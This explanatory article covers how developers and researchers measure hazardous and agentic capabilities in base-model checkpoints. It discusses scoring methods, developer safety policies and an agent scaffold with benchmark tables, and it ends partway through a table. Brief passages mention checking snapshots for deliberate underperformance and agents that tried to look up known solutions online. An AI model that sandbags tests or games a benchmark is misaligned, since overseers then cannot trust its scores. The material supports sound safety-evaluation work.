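# Drawing out hazardous and agentic capabilities from base-model checkpoints during training

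## What is a base-model checkpoint, and why test one for dangerous capabilities?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way, partly so that they can restart after a hardware fault. A base model has learned only to predict text and has had no later training to follow instructions. A base-model checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved before any such later training.

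Developers, governments and independent researchers test AI models for hazardous capabilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They also test for agentic capabilities, meaning the ability to carry out a long task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer and reacting to the results. Most of these tests assume the model follows instructions and uses tools when asked. A base checkpoint does neither reliably, so a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out.

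Several methods can reduce that doubt, including careful prompts, programs that connect a text-completing model to tools, and brief additional training on a copy of the checkpoint. Researchers have tried them mostly on small or open models, because few developers publish intermediate checkpoints of their largest models. Most of this work has also been in mathematics and coding, where a computer can easily grade the answers. Applying the results to frontier models (the most capable of their time) or to hazardous subjects therefore requires extrapolation.

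### The stages of a training run

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the data. The model receives a passage and predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. In one common schedule, it rises briefly at the start and then stays constant for a long period called the stable phase. A checkpoint from the first days of a run produces grammatical text that soon becomes incoherent. One from late in the stable phase can complete computer code, recall many facts and imitate most kinds of writing. It can often learn a task from a few-shot prompt, which gives several solved examples before the new case. It does not reliably respond to a question with an answer, and it tends to keep writing after the answer is complete.

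Near the end of pretraining, the developer lowers the learning rate towards zero in a phase called the cooldown. The weights settle and scores on ordinary tests usually improve, but the model still only continues text. The developer can also run a cooldown earlier by starting a side run, called a branch, from a checkpoint while the main run continues unchanged.

Mid-training switches the model to selected data such as mathematics, code, question-answer pairs and records of agents at work. Many developers do this during the cooldown, so the two stages overlap. A checkpoint taken afterwards will often answer a bare question, because it has seen many questions followed by answers, and it may produce passable tool commands. Some developers still publish such a model as a "base" model. Two base models with similar knowledge can therefore differ a good deal in how readily they respond to a test.

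Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example prompts with the desired answers. A checkpoint taken after SFT follows instructions, keeps to a conversational format and stops when it has finished. If the examples included refusals, it also refuses some requests. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. After enough RL, a model can work through long problems and recover from mistakes while using tools. Developers vary this order and may repeat stages.

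Suppose an assistant and a base model are both given the prompt "What should I pack for a weekend of camping?" The assistant would list a tent, a sleeping bag, a torch and so on. The base model might continue with "Can I bring my dog? Where do I park? Our rangers hear these questions every summer." That is a reasonable prediction, because on the web a line like the prompt often opens a page of frequently asked questions. But a tester looking for a packing list would score it as zero. If the tester instead writes "Packing list for a weekend of camping, from the park's visitor guide: 1.", the same base model will probably list the tent and the sleeping bag.

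### Capability, elicitation and what a score means

A capability here is something a model can do under at least some conditions that a user or attacker could arrange. Elicitation is any attempt to make the model show what it can do, and under-elicitation is a test result below what better elicitation would have obtained. In the camping example, the prompt caused the under-elicitation. The conditions a user could arrange might include further training, and enough training can teach a model an ability it didn't have. Testers who make a claim about a checkpoint's capability therefore have to state how much training they allowed.

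A test score is normally a lower bound on a model's capability, because a model that fails under one set of conditions may succeed under another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds that outside actors may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than the developer put into assessing the risk. Scores can also overstate capability. Guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and a faulty grader can accept wrong answers. Pretraining data gathered from the web may also contain the test questions, which is a particular worry with base models.

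The number of attempts also affects the score. Pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem succeeds. To estimate it, a tester draws n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counts the c that succeed, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Take eight attempts with one success. For k = 1 the fraction is C(7, 1)/C(8, 1) = 7/8, so pass@1 is 12.5%. For k = 4 it is C(7, 4)/C(8, 4) = 35/70, so pass@4 is 50%. On a test with many problems, the tester averages the results over the problems.

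A simpler method would take the observed success rate of 1/8 and compute 1 − (7/8)⁴, which gives about 41%. This method's estimates are too low on average, whereas the formula with combinations is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. It can still be far off in any single test. If the model solves a problem once in twenty attempts on average, it will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time, and the formula then gives zero for every k.

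A high pass@k with a low pass@1 means that the model rarely succeeds on a single attempt but is likely to succeed at least once in k attempts. How much this matters for safety depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A programmer can run fifty candidate programs and keep the one that works, but someone following laboratory instructions has no such easy check, and each wrong attempt uses up time and materials. Results for large k therefore carry over from coding to parts of cybersecurity more easily than to biology.

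### Why take a reading before post-training?

One reason to test early is to leave time to prepare safeguards. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of its policy, OpenAI observed that many safeguards for high-risk models, such as stronger security, need lead time. It committed to having hardened security in place by the time a model's risk without safeguards reached "high", and to acting on forecasts as well as measured results. Security matters at the base stage because someone could already steal the weights. A thief could do the post-training privately, usually for a small fraction of the cost of pretraining, and refusals that the developer meant to add later would offer no protection.

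Test results from a checkpoint can also help a developer decide whether to start the next stage of training. OpenAI illustrated this in 2023 with a hypothetical case in which its staff discover a much more effective prompting technique. The model itself has not changed, but new estimates made with the technique project that it will reach "critical" cybersecurity risk within six months, while it is still in training. Training then stops until safeguards can bring the risk back down to "high". The 2025 version of the policy likewise requires OpenAI to halt further development at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

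In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, after internal evaluations. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which also cited a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, reported that OpenAI had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while staff did smaller-scale training and evaluations. The episode shows that a developer will hold back a training stage on preliminary evidence. However, OpenAI did not attribute these decisions to a test on a base checkpoint, so the episode does not show that base-model tests can supply that evidence.

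One argument against relying on early tests is that post-training can add abilities as well as reveal them, so a developer who sees a low score on a base checkpoint might put off security work that the finished model will need. Waiting for a version that follows instructions could give a clearer answer but would leave less time to prepare. An early test is most useful when the score is high, because the developer then has a reason to act at once. A low score is informative only to the extent that the tester can estimate how much the test missed.

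### What developers have committed to

OpenAI's 2023 text is unusually specific. The company committed to evaluating base models, with tailored prompts where appropriate, and versions without safeguards that were fine-tuned for the kind of misuse being tested. It would run these evaluations before, during and after training, including on checkpoints, and whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there had been a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, so a run with twice the computation and algorithms 1.5 times as efficient has three times the effective compute.

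Even testing at every doubling of effective compute leaves wide gaps late in training. If a run uses the same methods throughout and ends with eight times the effective compute of the developer's previous model, it would be tested a quarter of the way through (at two times), halfway through (at four times) and at the end (at eight times). Half of the pretraining, probably including the cooldown, would pass between the last two tests.

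METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists concrete timelines for evaluation, for example during training, among the elements of such policies. The current texts of three leading developers keep the idea of testing during development but fix no interval for it in their provisions on when to test:

| Developer and version | When the developer tests or reports | Position on checkpoints during training |
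|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Before covered deployments, including every frontier model planned for external release | Selects an appropriate checkpoint if forecasts and threat models suggest severe risk during development |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, July 2026 | Publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some new models | Covers deployed models, including certain models in internal use |
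| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Before the first external deployment of a new frontier model | Assesses risk "as appropriate" on various checkpoints or versions |

OpenAI has made the clearest change, replacing a rule triggered by growth in compute with a judgement about whether a development checkpoint needs testing. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, states that risk assessment "may take place" during development. In its August 2026 post, OpenAI promised to revise the Preparedness Framework to bring safeguards together across training and deployment, so the present wording may not last.

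Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) says the policy began in September 2023 as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Its reporting requirements apply to models in use, including internal models that Anthropic deploys for purposes such as large-scale, fully autonomous research. They would not ordinarily cover a base checkpoint in storage.

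Google DeepMind's most definite provision on checkpoints covers a later stage, the end of a post-training run, when it checks various checkpoints for a material change in capability since the last full assessment. These checks come too late to help decide whether to start post-training. Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds", results meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level, which provide a safety margin between assessments.

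### Which snapshots developers report testing

Practice can go further than policy requires. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the testing report released with the models, describes evaluations of snapshots from various points in training. Anthropic tested several "helpful, honest, and harmless" snapshots, which had undergone broad safety training; several "helpful-only" snapshots, which had no safeguards or other harmlessness training; and the final release candidates. Different snapshots did best in different domains, so the capabilities report for Anthropic's decision-makers included every snapshot's scores, a sensible precaution if each score is a lower bound. Anthropic also considered the trend during training.

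Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the same list of snapshot types. It also mentions two "partially-trained snapshots", in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic searched transcripts from these and two other snapshots for refusals or deliberate underperformance in its dangerous-capability tests. It is unclear from this phrase whether the partial training had already included instruction-following. Anthropic reported that a helpful-only version of the later Claude Opus 5 remained well below the capability needed to run an influence operation autonomously.

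Testing helpful-only snapshots avoids refusals, which can hide what a model can do. But these snapshots have been post-trained to follow instructions, so their scores include whatever post-training added. The scores don't show what a tester would have found in the base checkpoint weeks earlier, or how much that test would have missed. No frontier developer appears to have published hazard-test results for a raw base checkpoint. Developers may run such tests privately, and OpenAI committed in 2023 to running them, but without published results outsiders can't judge how well the tests work.

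## What can prompting alone draw out of a checkpoint?

A tester can vary what the checkpoint has to do without changing its weights. The least demanding tests supply a correct answer and measure the probability the checkpoint assigns to it. More demanding tests ask the model to choose among written-out answers, name the letter of an answer, or write the answer itself. Each step brings the test closer to real use but also adds a way to fail that is unrelated to knowledge of the subject.

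The published evidence on these tests again comes mostly from open models and harmless subjects. A lettered multiple-choice question about toxins has the same format as one about photosynthesis, so the same kinds of failure should occur on hazardous subjects, though the effects may differ in size.

### The probability of a known answer

A tester can feed in a question followed by its correct answer and multiply together the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's tokens. The product is P(answer | question). Long answers have low probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so testers usually divide by length:

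bits per byte = −log₂ P(answer | question) / (number of bytes in the answer)

A byte is a unit of computer storage that normally holds one English letter. If a model assigns a 12-byte answer a probability of 1/64, the answer takes −log₂(1/64) = 6 bits, or 0.5 bits per byte. Lower values are better. Developers often record the loss L instead, the average of −ln P over the tokens, where P is the probability of each token. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion: bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × L / ln 2. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

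This measure can show progress long before a model succeeds at anything. If training raises the probability of a correct program from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻¹⁵, the later checkpoint is much closer to writing that program, even though both checkpoints will fail in any feasible number of attempts.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured how much this helps. They defined a benchmark's signal as the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the mean score. Its noise was the standard deviation of the scores at the last few checkpoints of one run, again divided by the mean. For 1-billion-parameter models, replacing the usual pass-or-fail score with bits per byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks.

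A clear signal is useful to a safety tester only if it predicts later success. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and tested whether small models' results could predict which of two datasets would produce the better large model. On two coding tests, the small models' accuracy was almost useless for this, but the probability they gave to correct answers picked the right dataset about 80% of the time. On two mathematics tests, neither measure did much better than chance. Those predictions passed 80% only when the researchers predicted the large model's answer probabilities instead of its accuracy. Heineman and colleagues, who reported good results for mathematics, also used one measure for both the small and the large models. In mathematics, then, a small model's answer probabilities seem to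 predict a large model's answer probabilities better than they predict how many problems it will solve.

A longer reference answer gives the tester more to measure. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) passed expert solutions through a model and recorded measures at each token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five guesses. They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens. They forecast the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on ten multiple-choice tests at training step 1.4 million, using checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from ordinary loss. For harder reasoning tests, they extrapolated only the measures along the pretraining run, not accuracy. They did not test the method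 on agentic or long-context tasks.

All these methods give the model the correct preceding text before each prediction. In real use, the model has to continue from its own mistakes. If it took an acceptable step 99% of the time and could not recover from a bad one, it would complete a 200-step task only about 13% of the time. The measures also depend on wording, since a checkpoint may have learned a fact well and still assign a low probability to the tester's wording of it.

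### Written-out answers and lettered answers

Multiple-choice questions reduce the problem of wording because the tester compares several answers. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, describes two formats. In the written-out (cloze) format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester measures the probability of each full answer. In the lettered format, the prompt also lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the tester compares the probabilities of the four letters.

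Written-out answers need a correction for length. For an answer a and a question q, Gu and colleagues list four scores that testers use:

- no correction: ln P(a | q)
- per token: ln P(a | q) / (number of tokens in a)
- per character: ln P(a | q) / (number of characters in a)
- relative to the answer's usual probability: ln [P(a | q) / P(a | u)], where u is the bare prompt "Answer:"

The last score helps when the correct answer contains unusual words, such as "whirlpool bath" instead of the more common "bathtub". Which score works best depends on the test. The per-character score worked best for all 15 base models on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description.

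Suppose that a tester asks an early checkpoint, "Which gas do green plants take in to make sugar?" and obtains these invented values:

| Option | Probability of the letter | ln P(answer) | Characters, with leading space | ln P per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. oxygen | 0.31 | −3.2 | 7 | −0.46 |
| B. carbon dioxide | 0.22 | −4.0 | 15 | −0.27 |
| C. nitrogen | 0.25 | −4.4 | 9 | −0.49 |
| D. methane | 0.14 | −5.1 | 8 | −0.64 |

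In the lettered format the checkpoint picks A, which is wrong. If it picks A on every question, it will score about 25% on a test that spreads the correct answers evenly over the letters. With written-out answers, oxygen also has the highest uncorrected score, partly because the word is short. Carbon dioxide has the highest per-character score by a clear margin, so the checkpoint has learned something about photosynthesis that the lettered test missed.

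Early checkpoints fail the lettered format because they must also connect each letter with the text beside it, judge the texts, and then produce the letter instead of the answer. Ordinary prose gives little practice at this. Gu and colleagues followed an open 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B-0424, on MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects. Its lettered score stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens of training, although its written-out score had been above chance for some time. The lettered score then rose above the written-out one.

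A sharp rise of this kind can happen with no gain in knowledge at all. Let K be the share of questions whose answers the checkpoint knows well enough to pick out, and let f be the share on which it handles the letters properly. If it guesses on the rest, then

expected lettered score = f × K + (1 − f) × 25%

With K fixed at 60%, the score rises from 28.5% to 56.5% as f goes from 0.1 to 0.9. A safety team that saw only the lettered scores might conclude that the model suddenly learned a hazardous subject between two checkpoints, when it had learned the subject gradually and much earlier.

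Running both the lettered and written-out formats helps, but a flat written-out score doesn't prove that knowledge has stopped growing, because the format itself limits the score. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% on the lettered version of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but only 69.0% on the written-out version. Some questions make sense only when the options are visible, such as those with "none of the above" as an answer. Very easy lettered questions are a useful control. If a checkpoint can't pick the colour from a list of one colour and three animals, its lettered score on virology is very weak evidence of what it knows about the subject.

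Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and keeping the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a later family of open models, follows the same practice. This is a sensible way to estimate a lower bound on capability, though the higher of two noisy scores will be slightly too high on average.

The right format also depends on the task, even for finished models. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 released models with no solved examples in the prompt. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with written-out answers. On HellaSwag the order reversed, with 34.4% for letters and 70.8% for written-out answers. Adding up to ten solved examples narrowed the gaps but often did not close them.

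Both formats test recognition. A model may recognise the right reagent in a list of four but be unable to name it without the list, and it may name every reagent but be unable to write a working procedure. Neither format requires the model to write a long output or respond to events over several turns.

### Few-shot and assistant-style prompts

Testers usually check what a checkpoint can write by giving it a few-shot prompt with every problem in the same layout. The model often writes another problem after its answer, so the test program cuts the output where the new problem starts and extracts the answer from the text before it.

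Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters and tested its base checkpoints with eight solved examples in the prompt, which worked better than the other numbers they tried. After 4 billion tokens of training, the checkpoint solved about 2% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt, and about 18% once it had also been given RL training. Part of that difference may be new learning, but prompting alone would have given a tester no sign of how quickly the score could rise.

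The solved examples in a prompt can mislead a model as well as help it. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote arithmetic prompts in which the answers to the solved examples ran 1, 2, 3, but the correct answer to the next problem broke the sequence. Models often continued the sequence instead of doing the sum. A tester could create the same problem by accident, for instance by choosing examples whose correct letters run A, B, C. OLMES avoids this by using five hand-picked examples per task with a balanced spread of answers.

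Few-shot prompts work poorly for long tasks. A solved school problem takes up a few lines, but a record of a day spent investigating a computer network could fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Early checkpoints often have short windows, since developers tend to extend them late in training. Bansal and colleagues' model was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The tester also needs solved examples, which are harder to get when no model or willing expert has completed the task.

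A related method is to have the base model continue a document in which a helpful assistant answers questions. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for it in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They compared base models with their post-trained versions token by token and found that the most likely next token was the same at most positions. The differences were mainly stylistic, such as opening phrases and safety warnings. Their prompt, URIAL, consists of a general description of the assistant and as few as three fixed example exchanges. On their own test set, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat some post-trained versions.

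Later work has narrowed the claim. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that URIAL fell short of instruction tuning on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, and that the shortfall was larger for more capable base models. More and better examples, together with careful sampling settings, narrowed the gap. The larger shortfall in more capable models is the most worrying result for testers of frontier checkpoints, because it suggests that the prompt misses the most in the models where a missed capability would matter most.

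Agreement at most positions can also hide important differences, because a single token can decide whether a model checks its work or commits to a wrong approach, and everything after it follows from that choice. The comparison also used finished base models, which have seen far more questions and answers than a checkpoint from early in the stable phase. An assistant-style prompt is still an easy way to get readable answers to open questions. But it can lead a base model to imitate an assistant's refusals, and it gives the model no practice at using tools, so agent prompts need a more elaborate setup.

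### Variation between neighbouring checkpoints

Any of these scores can change from one checkpoint to the next without a lasting change in ability. Heineman and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter model's ARC-Challenge scores spanned 1.7 percentage points over its final 30 checkpoints. Averaging the scores of several neighbouring checkpoints made their predictions more reliable on most tests.

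Some changes are far larger. On the arithmetic prompts with misleading sequences, Wen, Wu and colleagues found that the open model OLMo3-32B was 81% accurate after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. They scored the probabilities of fixed answers, so an inability to finish or format a response can't explain the collapse. Merging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. The models' scores were stable on ten ordinary tests, which suggests that the problem arises when a prompt brings two strategies into conflict.

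This is a reason to try several neighbouring checkpoints in a safety test. Averaging their scores works for tracking a trend, but a developer who wants to know what a thief could obtain should take the best checkpoint and retest it on fresh questions, in case its score was due to chance.

The choice of questions can reduce the ordinary kind of noise. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted a method from computerised school exams, which give harder questions to students who are doing well. The method uses this formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

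P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success, P, rises with ability. A question provides a² × P × (1 − P) of information about θ, which is greatest when P is one half. A question that a checkpoint has only a 2% chance of getting right provides about a thirteenth as much information as an equally discriminating question that it would get right half the time. The program therefore estimates θ after each answer and selects the most informative question remaining.

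Hofmann and colleagues estimated question difficulties from the results of 102 other models, then tested between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six pretraining runs. With 50 questions per test, their measure of step-to-step variation was 6.5 using their method, compared with 19.1 using randomly chosen questions. Over the last 30% of OLMo2-7B's training, estimated ability kept rising even though ordinary accuracy on HellaSwag showed no consistent rise.

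The method would be harder to use for hazardous capabilities. It needs results from many other models on the same questions, and organisations often keep hazardous questions private. Questions that none of the earlier models could answer all receive the same maximum difficulty, so the method can't rank a new frontier model's performance on them until someone updates the estimates. It also treats each answer as either right or wrong. If a checkpoint fails because of the lettered format, the method will estimate a low ability and then give it easier questions in the same format.

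### Many samples, and sampling for likely sequences

A checkpoint that usually fails may still succeed occasionally, and pass@k measures this. Bansal and colleagues reported pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 for their base checkpoints, and found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher one afterwards. Repeated sampling is therefore an early indicator of performance after RL that takes little compute, at least for mathematics with a model of this size.

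Pass@k depends on how a checkpoint's successes are spread over the problems. Suppose pass@1 is 2%. If the checkpoint has the same 2% chance on every problem, pass@32 is 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. If it always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest, pass@32 is still 2%. Any method that made successful attempts more frequent would help the first checkpoint a great deal and the second not at all, but a test with one attempt per problem can't distinguish them. On multiple-choice questions, pass@k is meaningless for large k because guessing will eventually find the right answer.

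A tester can change how samples are drawn instead of drawing more of them. Most programs let the user lower the temperature, which makes already likely tokens even more likely at each step. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed favouring sequences that are likely as a whole. The method draws an entire answer x with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the model's probability for that answer and α is greater than 1.

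The difference appears when a likely first step has many possible continuations, so that no single full answer starting with it is likely. For example, a model might start with step A 60% of the time and then continue in one of six equally likely ways, giving each full answer a probability of 0.1. The other 40% of the time, it starts with step B and always continues the same way, so that answer has a probability of 0.4. With α = 4, sharpening only the first step gives A a probability of 0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴), or about 84%. Sharpening whole answers instead gives B a probability of 0.4⁴ / (6 × 0.1⁴ + 0.4⁴), or about 98%.

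There are too many possible answers to calculate these weights exactly, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes an answer, then repeatedly picks a point in it, rewrites everything after that point and decides whether to keep the new version by a rule that favours more probable text. On tests of mathematics, coding and graduate-level science, the method came close to RL training and sometimes exceeded it, without changing the model's parameters or using an external checker. It generates several times as much text for each answer.

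These results may not hold for early checkpoints. Karan and Du used finished models, including one that its developer had trained heavily on mathematics, and in such a model a likely answer is often correct. An undertrained model may give high probability to repetitive text or common misconceptions. Favouring likely text also can't help when the model gives correct answers low probability, as it might in a subject that was rare in its training data. The method is also harder to apply to long tasks with tools, because rewriting the middle of an attempt means restoring the environment to its state at that point.

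### Labels from the model's own consistency

Few-shot prompts need correct examples, and in some hazardous or very difficult subjects a tester may not have them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, obtained labels from the model itself. Their method starts with a set of unlabelled items, for example proposed solutions to mathematics problems, and searches for the set of labels that maximises

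α × Σ ln P(label i | item i, all the other labelled items) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the weight of the first part. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the others, as it can if the labels follow a concept that it already has. The second part penalises logical conflicts, such as marking two solutions correct when their final answers differ. The program begins with a few random labels, adds and revises them one at a time, and usually keeps the changes that raise the total.

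The search for labels leaves the model's weights unchanged. Wen, Ankner and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the labels, although a tester could put the labels in a few-shot prompt instead. When tested on checking mathematics, judging truthfulness and choosing the more helpful response, the fine-tuned models did about as well as models trained on correct labels and better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels.

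The method can find only distinctions that are already prominent in the model. It did no better than chance when the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. A checkpoint might similarly divide laboratory protocols by how professional they sound when the tester wanted to know which ones work. The labels would be highly consistent either way, so only a sample checked by an expert could reveal the error. Long items are also a problem because the prompt must contain many labelled items at once, and they soon exceed the context window. Since the output is a label, a good result shows that the checkpoint can judge a protocol or an exploit, but doesn't test whether it can write one.

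## Can a base model work as an agent without chat training?

In an agent test, a model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, often dozens of times. A program called a scaffold runs this loop by passing the model's text to tools, such as a command line, and returning the results to the model. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory.

Ordinary scaffolds are built for models that have had chat training. They put general instructions in a system prompt at the start and wrap each message in a chat template, special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. They also require tool calls in an exact format. A base model may write a command that the scaffold can't parse, or it may write a valid command and then make up the tool's output. The scaffold returns an error message or ends the attempt, and the tester records a failure.

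Small faults in the setup can do as much damage. msr-spare's *msr-agentic-ptb-opus-max*, an unreviewed record of an experiment that an AI agent ran, describes tests of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open base model with 9 billion parameters. The model's files did not set the end-of-turn marker as a stopping point, so the model ran on and made up the user's next message. With that fault fixed, the model solved 4.4% of 250 software tasks. Correcting the scaffold's working directory and adding a short prompt about how to proceed raised that to 27.6%. The exact figures need caution, but a sixfold rise without any training suggests that a low score in an unadapted scaffold is very weak evidence about the model.

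Language models were already running as agents through plain text completion in 2022, when a method called ReAct gave them a few worked examples that alternated written reasoning, actions such as searches, and the results of those actions. The models, some of which had no chat training, continued the pattern. The tasks were short by current standards, and for several years afterwards developers tested models as agents almost entirely after post-training.

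### How ASAP turns an agent task into a document

Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, adapted existing scaffolds so that a base model can work on a long agent task by continuing a document. They call the method ASAP, for Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation. It uses no system prompt or chat template and leaves the model's weights unchanged. An attempt runs as follows:

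1. The scaffold starts the document with the task and the first three steps of another model's attempt at that task.
2. It adds the heading "Thinking". The base model continues with some reasoning and then one command, which it places between an opening and a closing tag.
3. When the closing tag appears, the scaffold stops the model, runs the command and pastes the output into the document as an observation.
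4. The scaffold adds a new heading and repeats the process until the model submits its work, gets stuck repeating itself or reaches 30 steps.

Stopping generation at the closing tag prevents the model from inventing the command's output. The layout combines Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists, with XML-style tags, which label the parts of a document. Both are common in pretraining data, and many software guides on the web also mix prose, commands and output.

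The opening steps come from instruction-tuned models, and every base model tested on a task receives the same ones. These steps typically list the project's files or open one that looks relevant. Qin and colleagues checked that the steps did not contain the solution. They used three steps because some longer openings revealed parts of the correct answer.

The scaffold also helps with two common failures. If the model submits before changing any source file, the scaffold rejects the submission and adds a hint that at least one file needs editing. If the model repeats an action without making progress, the scaffold blocks the repetition and adds a hint to try a different approach. A second failure of the same kind ends the attempt. The scaffold never supplies a command or an edit, so the model still has to solve the task itself.

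### Results on software, terminal and research tasks

Qin and colleagues tested six open base models on three benchmarks, giving each model eight attempts at every task. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problem reports from software projects, and an attempt succeeds if the agent's changes pass the project's tests. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 varied command-line tasks. BrowseComp-Plus contains research questions that take repeated searches to answer. For SWE-bench Verified, the researchers adapted two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Each cell below gives pass@1, then pass@8, in percent.

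| Base model | SWE-bench Verified (SWE-agent) | SWE-bench Verified (OpenHands) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 / 59.4 | 37.5 / 60.8 | 25.8 / 41.6 | 29.4 / 46.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 / 56.2 | 39.2 / 61.8 | 26.7 / 44.9 | 26.3 / 43.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 / 46.6 | 33.0 / 55.4 | 19.8 / 30.3 | 20.5 / 34.9 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 / 41.4 | 19.7 / 44.8 | 16.0 / 33.7 | 23.3 / 37.5 |
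| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 / 24.2 | 4.0 / 14.4 | 13.8 / 20.2 | 17.4 / 32.9 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 / 23.0 | 4.7 / 18.2 | 12.5 / 20.2 | 14.6 / 30.7 |

The best of these models fixed more than a third of the software problems on a single attempt, and about 60% in at least one of eight attempts. A released base model can therefore do substantial agent work without chat training, if the scaffold suits it.

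The choice of scaffold still mattered a good deal. Qwen3.5-9B scored 21.9% with SWE-agent and 33.0% with OpenHands, so testing with SWE-agent alone would have given a score about a third lower. The two weakest models did worse with OpenHands. The two scaffolds ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the same order). One scaffold is probably enough for a rough ranking, but a tester who wants a lower bound on capability should try at least two and keep the higher score.

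The models also differed widely in reliability across repeated attempts. With SWE-agent, MiMo-V2.5 solved 82 of the 500 problems every time in eight attempts. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 24% at least once, but none every time. One success in eight may be enough for an attacker who can check each result, but not if a failed attempt alerts the victim.

Memorised answers could inflate the software scores. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI coding company Cursor, notes that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results after finding evidence that frontier models could produce the official fixes from memory. Qin and colleagues checked whether models had searched for answers online. Of 24,000 attempts, 144 tried to use the network, and only 17 seemed to be looking for a known solution. This rules out online searching as an important cause of the scores, but the check didn't test for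 memorisation. The models ranked in roughly the same order on the other two benchmarks, so memorisation of these fixes probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

### How much the format and the opening steps matter

Qin and colleagues tested their design choices on a random sample of 100 SWE-bench Verified problems, with three attempts at each. All figures below are pass@1 with SWE-agent.

| Format | Opening steps supplied | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
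|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 3 | 4.33% | 14.67% |
| Markdown | 3 | 21.67% | 30.67% |
| XML | 3 | 27.00% | 38.00% |
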